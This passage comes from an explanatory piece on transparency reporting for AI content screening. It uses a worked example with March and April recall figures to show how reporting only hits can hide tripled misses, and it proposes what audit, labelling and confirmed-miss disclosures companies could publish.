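| Audit design | Random sample of everything let through, weighted towards high scores | Same, plus a sample of the unscreened traffic |
| Recall, with 95% range | 80% (77–83%) | 50% (45–56%) |

With the recall figures, the reader can calculate that there were about 1,000 dangerous conversations in March and 1,200 in April, which was one in 10,000 conversations in both months. Someone who saw only the hits would think dangerous conversations had become rarer, since hits fell by a quarter while traffic grew. Misses tripled from about 200 to 600. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The entries for coverage and threshold suggest the cause.

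Some of the entries need more detail to be useful. The company has to state what unit it counts and define what counts as dangerous, and it should give separate figures for each kind of danger where it has enough cases. The audit entry should state how many items people labelled, who labelled them, how often the labellers disagreed and which conversations they couldn't read. If the rules change, the company should label at least one sample under both the old and new rules.

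The company should also list reversals and confirmed misses under the period in which it made the original decision. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to call a check "uninformative" if it could not have revealed a problem.

Most of this takes little new work, because a company already knows its traffic, its thresholds and the number of flags its reviewers left unread. It could have published those figures alongside the hits, as Amazon eventually did with the precision of its million reports. Only the audit requires substantial new work. For common violations, a few hundred labels can be enough to show that recall is very low, as they were for personal attacks on Reddit. For rare dangers, a company that can't label millions of items can still publish its confirmed misses, which set an upper limit on its recall.
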